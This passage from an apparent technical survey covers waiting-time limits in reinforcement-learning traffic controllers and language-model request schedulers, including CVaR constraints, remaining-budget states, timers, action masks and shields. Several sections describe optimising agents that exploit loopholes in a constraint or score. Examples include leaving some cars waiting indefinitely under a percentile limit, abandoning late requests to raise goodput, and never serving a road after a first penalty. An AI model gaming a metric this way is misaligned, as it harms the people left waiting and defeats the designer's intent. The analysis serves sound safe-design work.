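If the designer allows at most 5% of side cars to wait more than 20 slots, the agent does best by leaving that 5% waiting indefinitely. Making one car in 20 wait 1,000 slots raises throughput from 1.75 to 1.93, and a wait of 10,000 slots raises it to 1.99. The rule still holds because a car over the limit counts once, however long it waits.

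Counting slots instead of cars removes most of this incentive. When 5% of cars wait 1,000 slots, the car at the light is over the limit in 71% of all slots. If the designer allowed the car at the light to be over the limit in only 5% of slots, the mean wait could not exceed about 21 slots, and throughput could not exceed 1.76. A single car could still wait 1,000 slots, but only if about 930 others waited 20 slots each.

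*Revisiting SLO and Goodput Metrics in LLM Serving* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the same loophole in goodput, a common score for language-model servers. Goodput measures how much work per second a server completes within its latency targets, known as service-level objectives. A request that has missed its target adds nothing to the score, so the server scores best by abandoning it partway. Wang and colleagues consider an abandoned request worse for the user than a late one. Their alternative gives credit for every token, or piece of text, delivered and subtracts a penalty for the time users spend with nothing to read.

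A reward can also contain the loophole. *Online Linear Programming for Multi-Objective Routing in LLM Serving* (2026) adds a fixed reward for each request whose first token arrives within a limit, and raises the weight of that reward to aim for a higher percentile. Other terms reward starting any request early, so serving a late request still earns a reward, but none of these terms depends on how long the request has already waited. A request that has missed the limit is therefore worth less than a new request of the same expected length.

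A percentile can hide very long waits for some requests even when nobody optimises for it. *Ranking Before Serving* (2025) compares five ways of ordering language-model requests, and shortest-job-first with known lengths had the lowest 90th-percentile latency. But in a simulation in *Clairvoyant*, pure shortest-job-first left a long request queueing for more than 300 seconds.

### Limiting the mean of the worst 5%

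Limiting the mean of the longest 5% of side-road waits to 20 slots also keeps the mean of all side-road waits at or below 20, so the best possible throughput is 1.75. The agent can reach that throughput only by making every side-road car wait exactly 20 slots.

A looser limit allows rare but extreme waits. A limit of 40 slots, for example, permits the last schedule in the table, in which one car in 1,000 waits 1,020 slots. The agent gains nothing from this schedule, because a steady wait of 40 slots also meets the limit and has a throughput of 1.88. Such a long wait would more likely come from unusual traffic or a poorly trained policy. In general, if the mean wait of the worst 5% is limited to C slots, at most a fraction 0.05 × C/M of the cars can wait M slots or more.

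The limit on the mean wait of the worst 5% of cars has to apply to each road separately. Once the side car's wait W reaches 13 slots, side cars make up less than 5% of the cars that pass. The 5% of all cars with the longest waits then includes every side car and some main-road cars that did not wait at all, and the mean wait of this group is 20W/(2W − 5). That is 11.4 slots when W is 20 and 10.3 when W is 100, so a limit of 11 slots across both roads would forbid a side-road wait of 20 slots but allow one of 100.

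The CVaR formula turns the limit into an ordinary average that a Lagrange multiplier can enforce. For a given threshold ν, each slot of waiting beyond ν counts 1/α times, or 20 times for the worst 5%. The algorithm adjusts ν along with the policy and the multiplier. As with any waiting limit, the agent also needs the elapsed wait in its state.

### Putting the remaining budget in the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim for an almost-sure limit without a multiplier. The agent starts each run with a budget d for a cost such as waiting, and each step's cost l reduces what remains. The remaining budget z is part of the state:

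z₀ = d, and zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − lₜ)/γ

Here γ is the cost's discount factor, which Sootla and colleagues set to 1 in their experiments. As long as z is not negative, the agent incurs the ordinary cost of its task. Once z is negative, a large cost n, ideally infinite, replaces the ordinary cost in every step.

At the two-road junction, each side car could have a budget of 20 slots that falls by one per slot. The remaining budget is then the elapsed-wait clock running backwards. Suppose the agent loses n from its reward in every slot that a car is over budget. If each car waits 20 + k slots, the average reward is

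2 − (5 + nk)/(20 + k)

For every penalty n above 0.25, this is highest at k = 0, so the wait is exactly 20 slots whatever the exact value of n. With the squared-wait penalty, by contrast, every change in the weight changed the wait. If n is below 0.25, the best policy never serves the side road. Doubling main-road traffic raises this threshold to 0.55, so a penalty of 0.3 no longer enforces the limit and the side road is never served. A designer should therefore set n far above the threshold for the busiest traffic.

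Sootla and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, ordinary learning algorithms still apply for any finite penalty n, because the best action depends only on the state and the remaining budget. As n grows, the optimal values approach those for an infinite penalty. If an optimal policy under the infinite penalty has a finite expected cost, it meets the limit with probability 1 and is the best policy that does so. But if no policy can meet the limit, they all have infinite cost under that penalty, so their costs don't show which is least bad.

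The original method also never refills the budget during a run. After a violation, the agent receives the penalty n in every remaining step whatever it does, so it has no incentive to serve the overdue car. At a junction, the budget should reset for each new car, so that serving an overdue car ends the penalty.

### Tests of budget methods

Sootla and colleagues added the budget to several standard learning algorithms. They used five training seeds and usually 100 test runs per policy. The baselines included agents with a Lagrange multiplier and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), another method for limits on averages. In a pendulum swing-up task with a budget of 30, no test run of the budget-based agents exceeded the limit, while some baseline runs did.

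In a double pendulum task with a budget of 40, the multiplier agent and CPO met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The average was misleading because some of their runs resembled those of an agent with no constraint.

In the harder Safety Gym tasks, a few of the budget-based agents' runs exceeded the limit, and a few others had poor task results, which lowered the average. Agents with a CVaR constraint failed on a robot-arm task and exceeded the limit in a significant number of Safety Gym runs.

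Both parts of the method matter. Without the remaining budget in its state, the double-pendulum agent became too cautious, left much of the budget unused and did worse at its task. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over the limit, but values of 10,000 and above caused some new violations. Sootla and colleagues attribute these to numerical problems, since the ordinary costs lay between 0 and 1. They also trained an agent with random starting budgets between 5 and 100, which gave a single policy for a range of limits. The method does not prevent violations during training.

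### How the form of the penalty determines the guarantee

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) includes the cost accumulated so far in the state and shows that different penalties lead to different guarantees. In the table, D is the total cost of a run, c is the limit and λ is the penalty weight. A run within the limit has no penalty.

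| Penalty for a run over the limit | Result for the best policy |
|---|---|
| λD, with λ infinite | No run exceeds c |
| λD, with λ finite but large enough | The mean cost is at most c, or at most a chosen share of runs exceeds c |
| The same fixed amount for every such run | Highest reward for some limit on the share of runs over c |
| λ(D − c) | Highest reward for some limit on the mean excess over c |

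Jiang, Mai and colleagues treat the limit on mean excess as a form of CVaR constraint. If the mean excess over a wait limit c is at most β, the CVaR formula shows that the mean wait among the longest-waiting share α is at most c + β/α. With a limit of 20 slots, a mean excess of one slot and a share of 5%, this bound is 40 slots. The schedule in which one car in 1,000 waits 1,020 slots reaches it.

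In the last two rows, the designer sets the penalty and finds out afterwards which limit it enforces. The designer can roughly estimate the penalty needed from the number of cars served. Over 720 slots, the junction serves about 1,440 cars with no waiting limit and 1,260 with a limit of 20 slots, so breaking the limit can gain at most 180 cars per run. With a fixed penalty F, a policy that breaks the limit in more than a fraction 180/F of runs scores lower than one that always complies. Guaranteeing that at most 1% of runs break the limit requires F = 18,000.

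If a junction controller is given a fixed penalty per run for exceeding a waiting-time limit, further violations in that run add no penalty. After the first violation, the best policy therefore keeps the main road on green for the rest of the run. A penalty that grows with the total excess over the limit avoids this problem.

In a grid world where an agent had to reach a goal and cross pits at most about once on average, both of their algorithms met the limit after roughly 1,000 episodes. Of two competing methods, one earned more reward but reached more than twice the limit, and the other learned more slowly and never met it. On a task of merging into motorway traffic with a CVaR limit, their method did slightly better than a specialised algorithm. They did not test percentile limits, and note that the penalty may need tuning for each environment.

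The bounded penalty that Yu, Bae and Lee put on a running shortfall, by contrast, enforces only a long-run average.

### Peak and average limits in FAirLight

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Fair and Environmentally Efficient Traffic Signal Controllers* (Haydari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes FAirLight, a traffic controller that combines a peak constraint, which should hold at every moment, with an average constraint, which should hold only in the long run. Haydari's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Efficient and Secure Intelligent Transportation Services* (2024), gives the full account. It applies the peak constraint to the length of each green light and the average constraint to carbon dioxide emissions.

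FAirLight aims to keep every green light to 45 seconds or less, and trains with a stricter limit of 35 seconds to leave a margin. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the emissions constraint, but the green limit is only a penalty applied to both the reward and the emissions cost. The formula for the green limit sums the differences between the limit and the length of each green over time, so short greens can offset long ones. With a limit of 45 seconds, for example, a 10-second green offsets an 80-second one.

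Haydari simulated one hour of traffic at a single junction and at 16 junctions in Hangzhou. The table gives average results from the last 100 training episodes. SAC-GNN uses FAirLight's learning algorithm without the constraints.

| Controller | Green violations, one junction | Travel time (s) | Green violations, Hangzhou | Travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pressure | 0 | 392.4 | 11,572 | 407.0 |
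| Deep Q-network | 24 | 161.0 | 4,892 | 355.9 |
| SAC-GNN | 41 | 166.1 | 1,266 | 341.7 |
| FAirLight | 5 | 156.0 | 277 | 337.7 |

In Hangzhou, FAirLight had 78% fewer violations than SAC-GNN, with slightly shorter travel times and 5% lower emissions. Some violations remained, so the peak limit does not hold almost surely. The number of violations is hard to interpret because it must include the same long green several times. Max-pressure had 723 violations per junction, but an hour has room for at most 80 greens of 45 seconds at each junction.

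The dissertation does not report the longest wait, and a maximum green time would not limit it. The controller chooses freely among four phases, so it could alternate between two of them and never give the left-turn lanes a green. Satheesh and Powell's skip limits address this problem.

Starvation can improve other measures. In some early training episodes at the single junction, emissions looked better because traffic from one direction was stuck, and idling cars emit less than moving ones.

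### Long waits in request scheduling

Several recent schedulers for language models and cloud services aim at the slowest requests directly. The scheduler in *Beyond Prediction* starts from first come, first served and gives short requests a limited advantage. It serves requests in order of arrival time minus a boost, where a request of size s gets

b(s) = (1/γ) · ln(1/(1 − e^(−γs)))

The parameter γ sets how strong the advantage is. With γ = 0.01, a request of size 10 has a boost of 235 time units and one of size 1,000 has almost none. The short request can therefore overtake the long one only if the long one arrived no more than about 235 units earlier. If the boost has a maximum, only requests that arrive within that time after a waiting request can overtake it, so an endless stream of short requests cannot starve it.

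The full system adapts this idea to limited memory, where interrupting a request adds substantial overhead. Its 99th-percentile completion time was up to 35–50% lower than under a rule that always serves the request with the least work left. That rule already used exact request lengths, so better predictions would not have closed the gap, which arises because the rule minimises the mean completion time.

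*Cascade* (Adnan, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a scheduler meets its latency target for six classes of prompt length, with the 1% of requests that have the longest prompts in the top class. A scheduler could miss the target for that entire class and still meet it for 99% of all requests. Jain's fairness index over the six classes would then be 0.83. The paper's scheduler ranks requests mainly by how much longer each can wait without missing its target. On average, it cut missed targets by 76% compared with first come, first served and by 31% compared with an existing scheduler that takes targets into account.

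Cascade never drops a late request, which avoids the abandonment that optimizing for goodput encourages. But it serves late requests after all those that can still meet their target, starting with the least late. During a long overload, the request furthest past its target would be served last, with no upper limit on its wait.

Whether a learned controller meets a latency limit can depend on the percentile chosen. *Learning to Remember* (2026) trains an agent to adjust computing capacity at the edge of a network, with a latency limit of 50 milliseconds. With two recurrent networks as memory, the agent's 95th-percentile latency was 37.7 milliseconds and its 99th was 59.1. With one network, the figures were 113.5 and 174.5. The two-network agent therefore kept at least 95% of requests within the limit, but fewer than 99%.

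### How many waits it takes to measure a tail

Strong guarantees depend on rare events, which are hard to estimate from samples. An engineer needs about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event of probability p. For a wait that affects one side car in 1,000, the engineer needs to simulate about 3,000 side cars. If side cars wait 20 slots on average and a slot lasts five seconds, 36 of them pass per hour, so the simulation must cover about 83 hours of traffic.

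By the same rule, if 500 independent test runs all stay within a limit, the true violation rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Tests alone therefore cannot confirm an almost-sure limit.

Estimating the size of the tail takes even longer. The light that starts a service with probability 1/18 at each opportunity produces side-road waits with a mean of 20 slots and a standard deviation of 17.5. The table shows approximately how many waits it takes to estimate each measure to within one slot, with 95% confidence.

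| Measure | Waits needed | Hours of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1,200 | 33 |
| 95th percentile | 22,000 | 620 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 46,000 | 1,270 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 234,000 | 6,500 |

For these waits, estimating the mean of the worst share α takes (2 − α)/α times as many samples as estimating the ordinary mean, which is 39 times as many at 5%. Only one wait in 20 falls in the worst 5%, and the cut-off is itself uncertain. These numbers are for a fixed policy. During training the policy keeps changing, so old samples gradually become less useful.

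Heavier tails make the problem worse. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives an error bound for percentiles that holds for any distribution, but its CVaR bounds assume that the tail is not heavy. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, cover heavy tails with an estimator that truncates extreme samples, if a certain moment of the distribution is bounded. Some queues do not meet even that condition. Markakis, Modiano and Tsitsiklis proved that very bursty data flows have infinite expected delay, so the mean of the worst 5% of delays is also infinite and cannot be estimated from any number of samples.

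In theory, too, learning to limit rarer bad outcomes can take many more samples. Researchers have mostly studied a stricter version of CVaR, called iterated CVaR, in which the agent considers the worst share τ of outcomes at every step instead of once for the whole run. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) proves that some problems unavoidably require very many samples when τ is small. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026), the best known upper bound on the number of samples grows as 1/τ², so going from the worst 5% to the worst 1% multiplies it by 25.

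A one-hour simulation has only 720 five-second slots, so it cannot record a wait of 1,000 slots. A simulator can instead start some runs with a car that has already waited a long time, much as Sootla and colleagues started training runs with small budgets. The agent then learns what to do in rare situations without waiting for them to occur. Those runs do not show how often such situations arise, so estimating the tail of the waiting-time distribution still requires long runs with ordinary starts.

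## Timers and action masks that force service

A timer can limit the longest wait without any estimate of how rare long waits are. At the two-road junction, it runs alongside the learned policy and repeats three steps whenever the main road is on green:

1. Update the side car's elapsed wait.
2. Let the agent choose between keeping the main road on green and starting a service.
3. If the wait has reached 18 slots, start a service whatever the agent chose.

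The car then passes in slot 20 of its wait. An agent that maximises throughput waits for the timer to force every service, so every side car waits exactly 20 slots. Other policies may start a service sooner, but no policy, even an untrained one, can keep a side car waiting longer than 20 slots. This limit holds at any level of main-road traffic, provided the detector and the clock work.

The throughput lost to the timer depends on traffic. With two main-road cars per slot, the timer lowers throughput from 2 to 1.75 cars per slot, a loss of 0.25. If main-road traffic doubles, the loss grows to 0.55, and the controller has no signal that shows the increase. A Lagrange multiplier would be higher in the heavier traffic, whereas with a timer the designer has to compare several limits to find out how much throughput the chosen one loses.

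### Maximum reds, fixed orders and ageing

This timer limits how long a light may stay red. Many traffic controllers instead limit the green, which protects waiting drivers only if the signal phases come in a fixed order. Yamamoto and Izawa's *A Fusion Approach of Reinforcement Learning and Traffic Engineering* describes such a controller from the Japanese company Omron. The agent can only keep the current phase or move to the next one. At the central junction in their tests, the four greens may last at most 69, 18, 64 and 11 seconds, and the whole cycle at most 180. The minor road, whose green may last 64 seconds, therefore has a red of at most 116 seconds. Drivers who need the minor road's right-turn arrow may wait up to 169 seconds for it.

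According to Yamamoto and Izawa, engineers in Japan keep most cycles within 180 seconds because longer ones irritate drivers and can lead them to run red lights. But a maximum red time limits only the wait for the next green, and a driver far back in the queue may need several greens to get through.

A maximum green guarantees even less if the agent can choose phases in any order. *Joint control of traffic signal phase sequence and timing* (Sun, Jia and colleagues, 2025) includes one to give quiet directions a fair share of green time. When it expires, the light may change to any other phase, so a quiet direction can still wait indefinitely, as under FAirLight's green limit.

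Ageing raises a user's priority the longer they wait. *Fairness-Aware and Latency-Controllable Scheduling for Chunked-Prefill LLM Serving* (2026) applies it to language-model requests, which gain priority with waiting time and lose it with remaining work. The balance depends on the ratio of the weights given to waiting time and remaining work. If a second of waiting counts as much as 100 tokens of work, a request with 2,000 tokens left ranks ahead of any 100-token request that arrives more than 19 seconds after it. Requests already in the queue all age at the same rate, so ageing protects them only against later arrivals.

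With ageing alone, the limit on waiting varies with traffic. At the two-road junction, suppose the side car's priority is the number of slots it has waited, and the main road's priority is nine times the number of cars arriving per slot. With two cars per slot, service starts when the side car has waited 18 slots. If traffic doubles, service starts at 36 slots, and the side car waits 38 slots in total.

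Promotion uses a threshold that does not depend on the competing traffic. Before each computation step, the scheduler in *Multi-Layer Scheduling for MoE-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives high priority to every request that has waited past the threshold. It ranks the rest by prompt length, shortest first. *Chimera* (2026) counts the consecutive scheduling rounds in which a request is passed over and promotes the request when the count exceeds a set number. The request returns to its normal rank after running for a certain number of rounds.

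### Replacing an action or masking it

With replacement, the agent proposes an action and the override substitutes another if the proposal breaks a rule. With an action mask, the override removes the forbidden actions first and the agent chooses from the rest. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the masked policy for an allowed action a as

π_m(a|s) = π(a|s) / (sum of π(b|s) over all allowed actions b)

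and as zero for a forbidden action. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.9 to the main road, 0.06 to side road A and 0.04 to side road B. If the main road's maximum green has expired, the mask raises A to 0.6 and B to 0.4, so the agent's preference between the side roads still counts. A replacement rule might always choose A.

At the two-road junction, only one action is left when the timer expires, so the light behaves the same under replacement and masking, but the training data differ. Under replacement, the agent may have proposed keeping the main road on green when the light in fact changed, and the designer must decide which action to record. Masking avoids this choice because the proposed and executed actions are the same. But a Q-learning update must then choose the best next action from only the allowed ones. Otherwise, the estimated value of a 17-slot wait could include the benefit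 of keeping the main road on green when the wait reaches 18 slots, which the timer never permits.

Krasowski and colleagues compared these methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms with ten seeds each. On the quadrotor, replacement gave a higher average reward than masking. When an action was replaced, recording the agent's proposed action and subtracting a penalty from the reward gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Recording the executed action instead made replacement perform worse, most clearly with PPO, which assumes that its data come from its current policy.

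Those results may not carry over to traffic lights. For continuous actions such as motor thrust, the masking method could handle only box-shaped sets of allowed actions, but this limit does not apply when the agent picks one of a few signal phases. In *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Sabatelli (2022) found that masking forbidden choices worked better than replacing them in a simulated rush hour at an eight-phase junction in Lemgo, Germany. Both kinds of controller enforced the same safety rules, including a maximum time for each phase. When the agent made a forbidden choice, the replacement controller kept the current phase or, if its time was up, moved to the next.

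They trained five agents of each kind. Two replacement agents got stuck with a poor policy, while none of the masked agents did. Three masked agents reached a good level within about 2.4 million steps, compared with 4.3 million for three replacement agents. The table gives averages for the best three agents of each kind.

| Override | Maximum vehicle wait (seconds) | Maximum pedestrian wait (seconds) |
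|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 62.2 | 14.1 |
| Mask | 53.3 | 18.7 |
| Mask with extra rules | 58.4 | 14.8 |

Masking shortened the longest vehicle waits but lengthened the longest pedestrian waits, because the agents learned to favour cars. The extra rules, which forbid sequences that annoy drivers, such as stopping a road's traffic and then giving the same road another green before anyone else, made training more consistent but lowered the reward slightly. The longest waits reported here are averages of the maximum on each lane or crossing, so the longest single wait at the junction was longer.

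### What Omron's time limits achieved

Yamamoto and Izawa tested their time limits on three simulated junctions along a main road, with a separate deep Q-network at each. Every phase had a minimum and a maximum duration. The table gives the average delay per car, in seconds, over 50 three-hour runs for each traffic pattern. In the second and third patterns, main-road traffic rises or falls during the middle hour.

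| Traffic | Fixed timetable | Agents without limits | Agents with time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 115.9 | 129.3 | 94.8 |
| Busier middle hour | 224.3 | 186.8 | 141.4 |
| Quieter middle hour | 97.5 | 99.1 | 77.2 |

Omron's headline figure is a fall from 116 seconds with the fixed timetable to 95 seconds with the limited agents. The reduction is 27% when the limited agents are compared with the same kind of agent without limits.

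Yamamoto and Izawa credit the minimum times for this result, so it is not evidence that maximum times shorten delays. Without minimum times, the agents often ended the main road's green at the central junction after about 3 seconds, too soon to clear the queue. With the limits, cycles at one of the outer junctions settled at 70 to 80 seconds, far below the maximum of 180, so the maximum times probably mattered little. The study does not report the longest waits.

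Another set of overrides in the same study, which made the outer lights follow the phases of the central one, raised the average delay in steady traffic to 322.9 seconds. Minor-road greens often ended after 3 seconds so that an outer light could catch up.

A maximum red can also be too short for the traffic. If each cycle loses L seconds while the lights change, and traffic needs a share λ of the junction's capacity, the shortest cycle that can carry the traffic is L/(1 − λ). At Omron's central junction, λ was 0.74 and the published cycle calculations imply a loss of about 12 seconds, so the minimum is about 46 seconds. In the busier hour, λ rose to 0.82 and the minimum to about 67 seconds. A timer that forces shorter cycles makes the queues grow, and drivers further back wait longer even though no red exceeds its maximum.

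### When several waits reach the limit together

Separate timers do not guarantee the limit when there are several side roads. Suppose cars on two side roads reach a wait of 18 slots together, and the light can switch directly between the roads with a single yellow. It serves the first car in slot 20 and the second in slot 22, two slots over the limit. If a car is always waiting on each road, this happens only once, because the two timers then run two slots apart. With random arrivals, it keeps happening.

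An earlier trigger prevents them. If n side roads can fall due together, the last car passes 2n slots after the trigger, so the trigger has to come when the wait reaches 20 − 2n slots, which is 16 for two roads and 10 for five. But a fixed early trigger lowers throughput unnecessarily when the clocks are staggered. With five side roads and a trigger at 10 slots, each car waits only 12 slots and throughput is 0.58 cars per slot, although 1.15 is possible within the 20-slot limit.

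A better rule ranks the side cars by elapsed wait and starts serving them when the k-th longest wait reaches 20 − 2k slots, for any k. If five cars have all waited equally long, it starts when their wait reaches 10 slots. Once their waits are two slots apart, it starts only when the longest reaches 18. This rule uses known service times to look ahead, and a shield looks ahead using a fuller model of the system.

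However, no trigger can increase capacity. Each side road needs one green and one yellow in every 20 slots, and returning to the main road takes another yellow. The table shows the highest throughput possible within the 20-slot limit.

| Side roads | Main-road green in every 20 slots | Throughput (cars per slot) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 15 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 9 | 1.15 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.55 |
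| 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 11 | Limit impossible | – |

Serving ten side roads takes all 20 slots, and serving eleven would take 22, so no rule can keep the limit with more than ten. If every service took three slots of its own, as in the earlier examples, the maximum would be six side roads.

In an overload, the timer can starve a road. Suppose cars on all eleven roads fall due together, and the light serves overdue roads in numerical order. By the time it has served road 10, the next car on road 1 is due, so the light goes back to road 1 and never reaches road 11. If it serves the longest wait first instead, every car waits 22 slots. The designer should decide in advance whether to keep ten roads within the limit and starve one, or let all eleven go slightly over it. A stated order of priority could, for example, put ambulances first and then whoever has waited longest.

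Admission control avoids the overload by limiting who joins the queue. A city could close the eleventh road or divert its traffic, and a server can refuse new requests once it reaches capacity. Waiting times do not include refused users, so the operator needs to report separately how many were refused.

### Promotion rules in language-model schedulers

A request promoted to the front of the queue may still have to wait for a busy server. *Clairvoyant* runs one request at a time and promotes the longest-waiting one after a timeout, set at three times the average service time of a short request. In a replay of 30 requests, 18.2% of the long ones waited past the timeout, which contradicts the paper's description of it as a strict upper bound on delay. The 99th-percentile wait for long requests was 190 seconds, compared with 195 under first come, first served.

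The timeout also reduces the benefit of serving short requests first. In simulations with highly variable request lengths, the median latency of short requests was lower than under first come, first served by 60% without the timeout and by 35% with it. A timeout one third as long preserved more of the benefit, with a 51% reduction, although it should promote more requests. The paper does not explain this.

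In *Ranking Before Serving*, requests get a higher priority after two minutes by default. This raised average latency slightly but cut 90th-percentile latency significantly, especially under heavy load. Both figures are latency divided by the length of the answer, so the same wait counts for less if the answer is long.

Promoting every overdue request can cancel the gain from serving short ones first. Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Quota-Based Aging for Prediction-Guided Scheduling in LLM Serving*, tested a quota as a remedy. After every five short requests, their scheduler admits one long request that has waited past a threshold set at the 80th percentile of earlier waits. They simulated it on 100 stretches of a request log from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Waits are in seconds.

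| Rule | Mean wait | 99th percentile, short requests | 99th percentile, long requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 0.179 | 0.771 | 0.766 |
| Short requests first | 0.123 | 0.285 | 2.097 |
| Short first, promote all overdue | 0.178 | 0.970 | 0.491 |
| Short first, promote by quota | 0.146 | 0.565 | 1.446 |

Unlimited promotion brought the mean wait almost back to that of first come, first served, and gave short requests a longer tail. The quota kept 59% of the reduction in the mean, but the 99th-percentile wait for long requests was still nearly twice that of first come, first served. The quota also does not set a fixed time limit. If ten older overdue requests are ahead of a long one, about 55 short requests may be served before it.

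These schedulers predict which requests will be short, and wrong predictions can make requests wait much longer. In a separate simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the scheduler put short requests first without any promotion. Mislabelling 5% of short requests as long raised the 99th-percentile wait of short requests from 1.24 to 7.03 seconds.

*Autellix* (2025) schedules programs that call a language model many times. It promotes a call when the program's total waiting time exceeds a set multiple of its service time. It doesn't use a simple time threshold because calls from long programs would then interrupt short ones. If the multiple were 5, a program with 2 seconds of service would qualify after waiting 10 seconds, and one with 60 seconds of service after five minutes. The limit grows with the program's service time, so long programs can still wait a long time.

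### Training with the timer switched on

An agent trained with a timer may learn to rely on it. At the two-road junction, the best policy while the timer works is to let it trigger every green light for the side road. If the timer fails or an engineer removes it, the side road never gets a green light.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) measured this kind of dependence in a navigation task with three agents and four obstacles. After training with a collision-preventing filter, agents collided without it in 98.3% of episodes under one standard algorithm and 8.0% under another. Also training the policies to imitate a filtered controller eliminated collisions in this task, but some remained in a more crowded task with 16 agents. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out that dependence is not a problem if the filter stays on after training.

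One cause of dependence on an override is action aliasing, a term used in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025). When an override turns different proposals into the same executed action, they all earn the same reward, so the agent cannot learn which was better. At the junction, the light changes at a wait of 18 slots whether or not the agent proposes it. A common remedy is to penalize each correction. With even a tiny penalty, the agent at the junction learns to start the service itself at 18 slots, with no change in waits or throughput, and it would then keep to the limit without the timer. An agent trained with a mask does not learn this, because it never tries the forbidden action.

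If the timer is off during training, the agent does not learn to plan for forced services. Suppose main-road traffic drops to one car per slot for three slots when a car on the side road has waited 14 slots. Serving the side road then loses a net two cars, compared with five if the timer forces a service in normal traffic four slots later. Going early also brings the next service forward, which loses about one more car, so it saves about two cars overall. An agent trained with the timer can learn to serve the side road during the lull. An agent trained without it accounts only for the loss of two cars, so it keeps the main road on green.

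Tests in robotics and control support training with the override on. In *FAITH* (2026), performance fell and safety worsened slightly when the agent did not train through its safety filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that robots learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained with a safety filter can reach the best policy within the safety limits if the filter prevents every violation and restricts the agent no more than necessary. A timer at 18 slots meets both conditions for a single side road. A fixed trigger at 10 slots for five side roads fails the second condition because it forces service before the limit requires it.

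The proof also assumes a Markov decision process, so the agent must observe the timer. Otherwise, the forced changes appear random to it. Müller and Sabatelli's agents observe how long the current phase has lasted, but Omron's agents observe only the phase and the traffic on each lane, so they cannot tell when a time limit is about to take effect.

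## Shields computed from a formal model

At the two-road junction, a timer must start the service when the side car has waited 18 slots, because the car passes two slots later. An engineer can calculate this threshold by hand for one side road, but the calculation gets harder with each additional road, slow detector or ambulance. A shield is an override that a program derives from a model of the system and a written property that must hold. If the model is correct, the property holds whatever the learned policy does.

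### From a written property to a blocked action

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, developed the method for hardware designs that are too complex to verify in full. Their first example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. Each road has a red or a green light, and a sensor reports approaching emergency vehicles. The designer writes down three properties:

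- The two roads never have green at the same time.
- While an emergency vehicle is approaching, both roads have red.
- Green never moves directly from one road to the other, because both must have red in between.

A program then builds the shield in four steps:

1. It turns the properties into an automaton, a diagram of states and permitted moves. Here the states are highway green, farm road green and both red, plus an error state for anything forbidden.
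2. It treats operation as a game. In each step the environment moves first, for instance by sending an ambulance, and the light then chooses its colours. The environment counts as an opponent, so a winning strategy has to work against every possible sequence of arrivals.
3. It computes the winning region, the set of states from which the light can avoid the error state for ever. The program starts with all permitted states and removes any from which the environment can force the light out of the set. It repeats this until no more states drop out.
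4. During operation, the shield passes on every action that stays inside the winning region and replaces any action that would leave it.

Computing the shield for the highway and farm road took a fraction of a second. Bloem and colleagues attached it to a controller with two planted bugs. In one rare situation the controller switched green directly from the farm road to the highway, and during an emergency it turned only the highway red. Both times the shield showed red on both roads for one step and then went back to using the controller's output. They call a shield k-stabilising if it departs from the controller's output for at most k steps in a row after an error, and here k was 1.

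None of the three properties limits how long a driver on the farm road can wait. A light that stays red on both roads forever satisfies all three, and so does one that keeps the highway green except during emergencies.

At the two-road junction, the designer can require that no car on the side road waits more than 20 slots, and include the car's elapsed wait in the model. The program first removes every state with a wait above 20, then works backwards. The table shows the states in which the main road has a green light.

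| Elapsed wait (slots) | If the main road keeps green | If a service starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 or less | Wait is at most 18, still winnable | Car passes by slot 19 | Both actions allowed |
| 18 | Wait is 19, already lost | Car passes in slot 20 | Only the service allowed |
| 19 | Wait is 20, already lost | Car passes in slot 21 | Outside the winning region |
| 20 | Wait is 21, over the limit | Car passes in slot 22 | Outside the winning region |

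With one side road, the shield is the same as the timer. With two, it also accounts for cars whose deadlines are close together, which separate timers do not. Suppose cars on roads A and B have waited 17 and 16 slots, and the light can switch between the side roads with a single yellow. The shield starts serving the side roads immediately, because the car on B would otherwise wait 21 slots. It also blocks the agent from serving B first, because the car on A would then wait 21 slots.

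### "Eventually" and "within 20 slots"

Researchers in formal verification distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. A finite record can show a violation of a safety property but never of a liveness property.

"Every side car passes within 20 slots" is a safety property, because a car still waiting in slot 21 violates it. "Every side car eventually passes" is a liveness property. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026) explain in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* that every finite history has some continuations that satisfy a liveness property like this one and some that violate it, so a monitor can never determine whether the property holds.

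A classical shield cannot enforce eventual service. It blocks an action only if a violation would then be unavoidable. Keeping the main road on green for one more slot never makes eventual service impossible, so the shield would let the agent postpone service in every slot.

Even a policy that eventually serves every car can exceed any waiting-time limit. For example, the wait could double with each side car, from 20 slots to 40, 80, 160 and so on. Long-run throughput would still approach 2 cars per slot, the same as if the side road were never served. Bloem and colleagues describe the same pattern in how long a shield takes to hand back control, with recoveries of 2, 4 and 8 steps, and point out that such a strategy needs unlimited memory. A controller with finite memory cannot keep doubling the waits, but its longest wait depends on its design and could be far above what the designer would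 accept.

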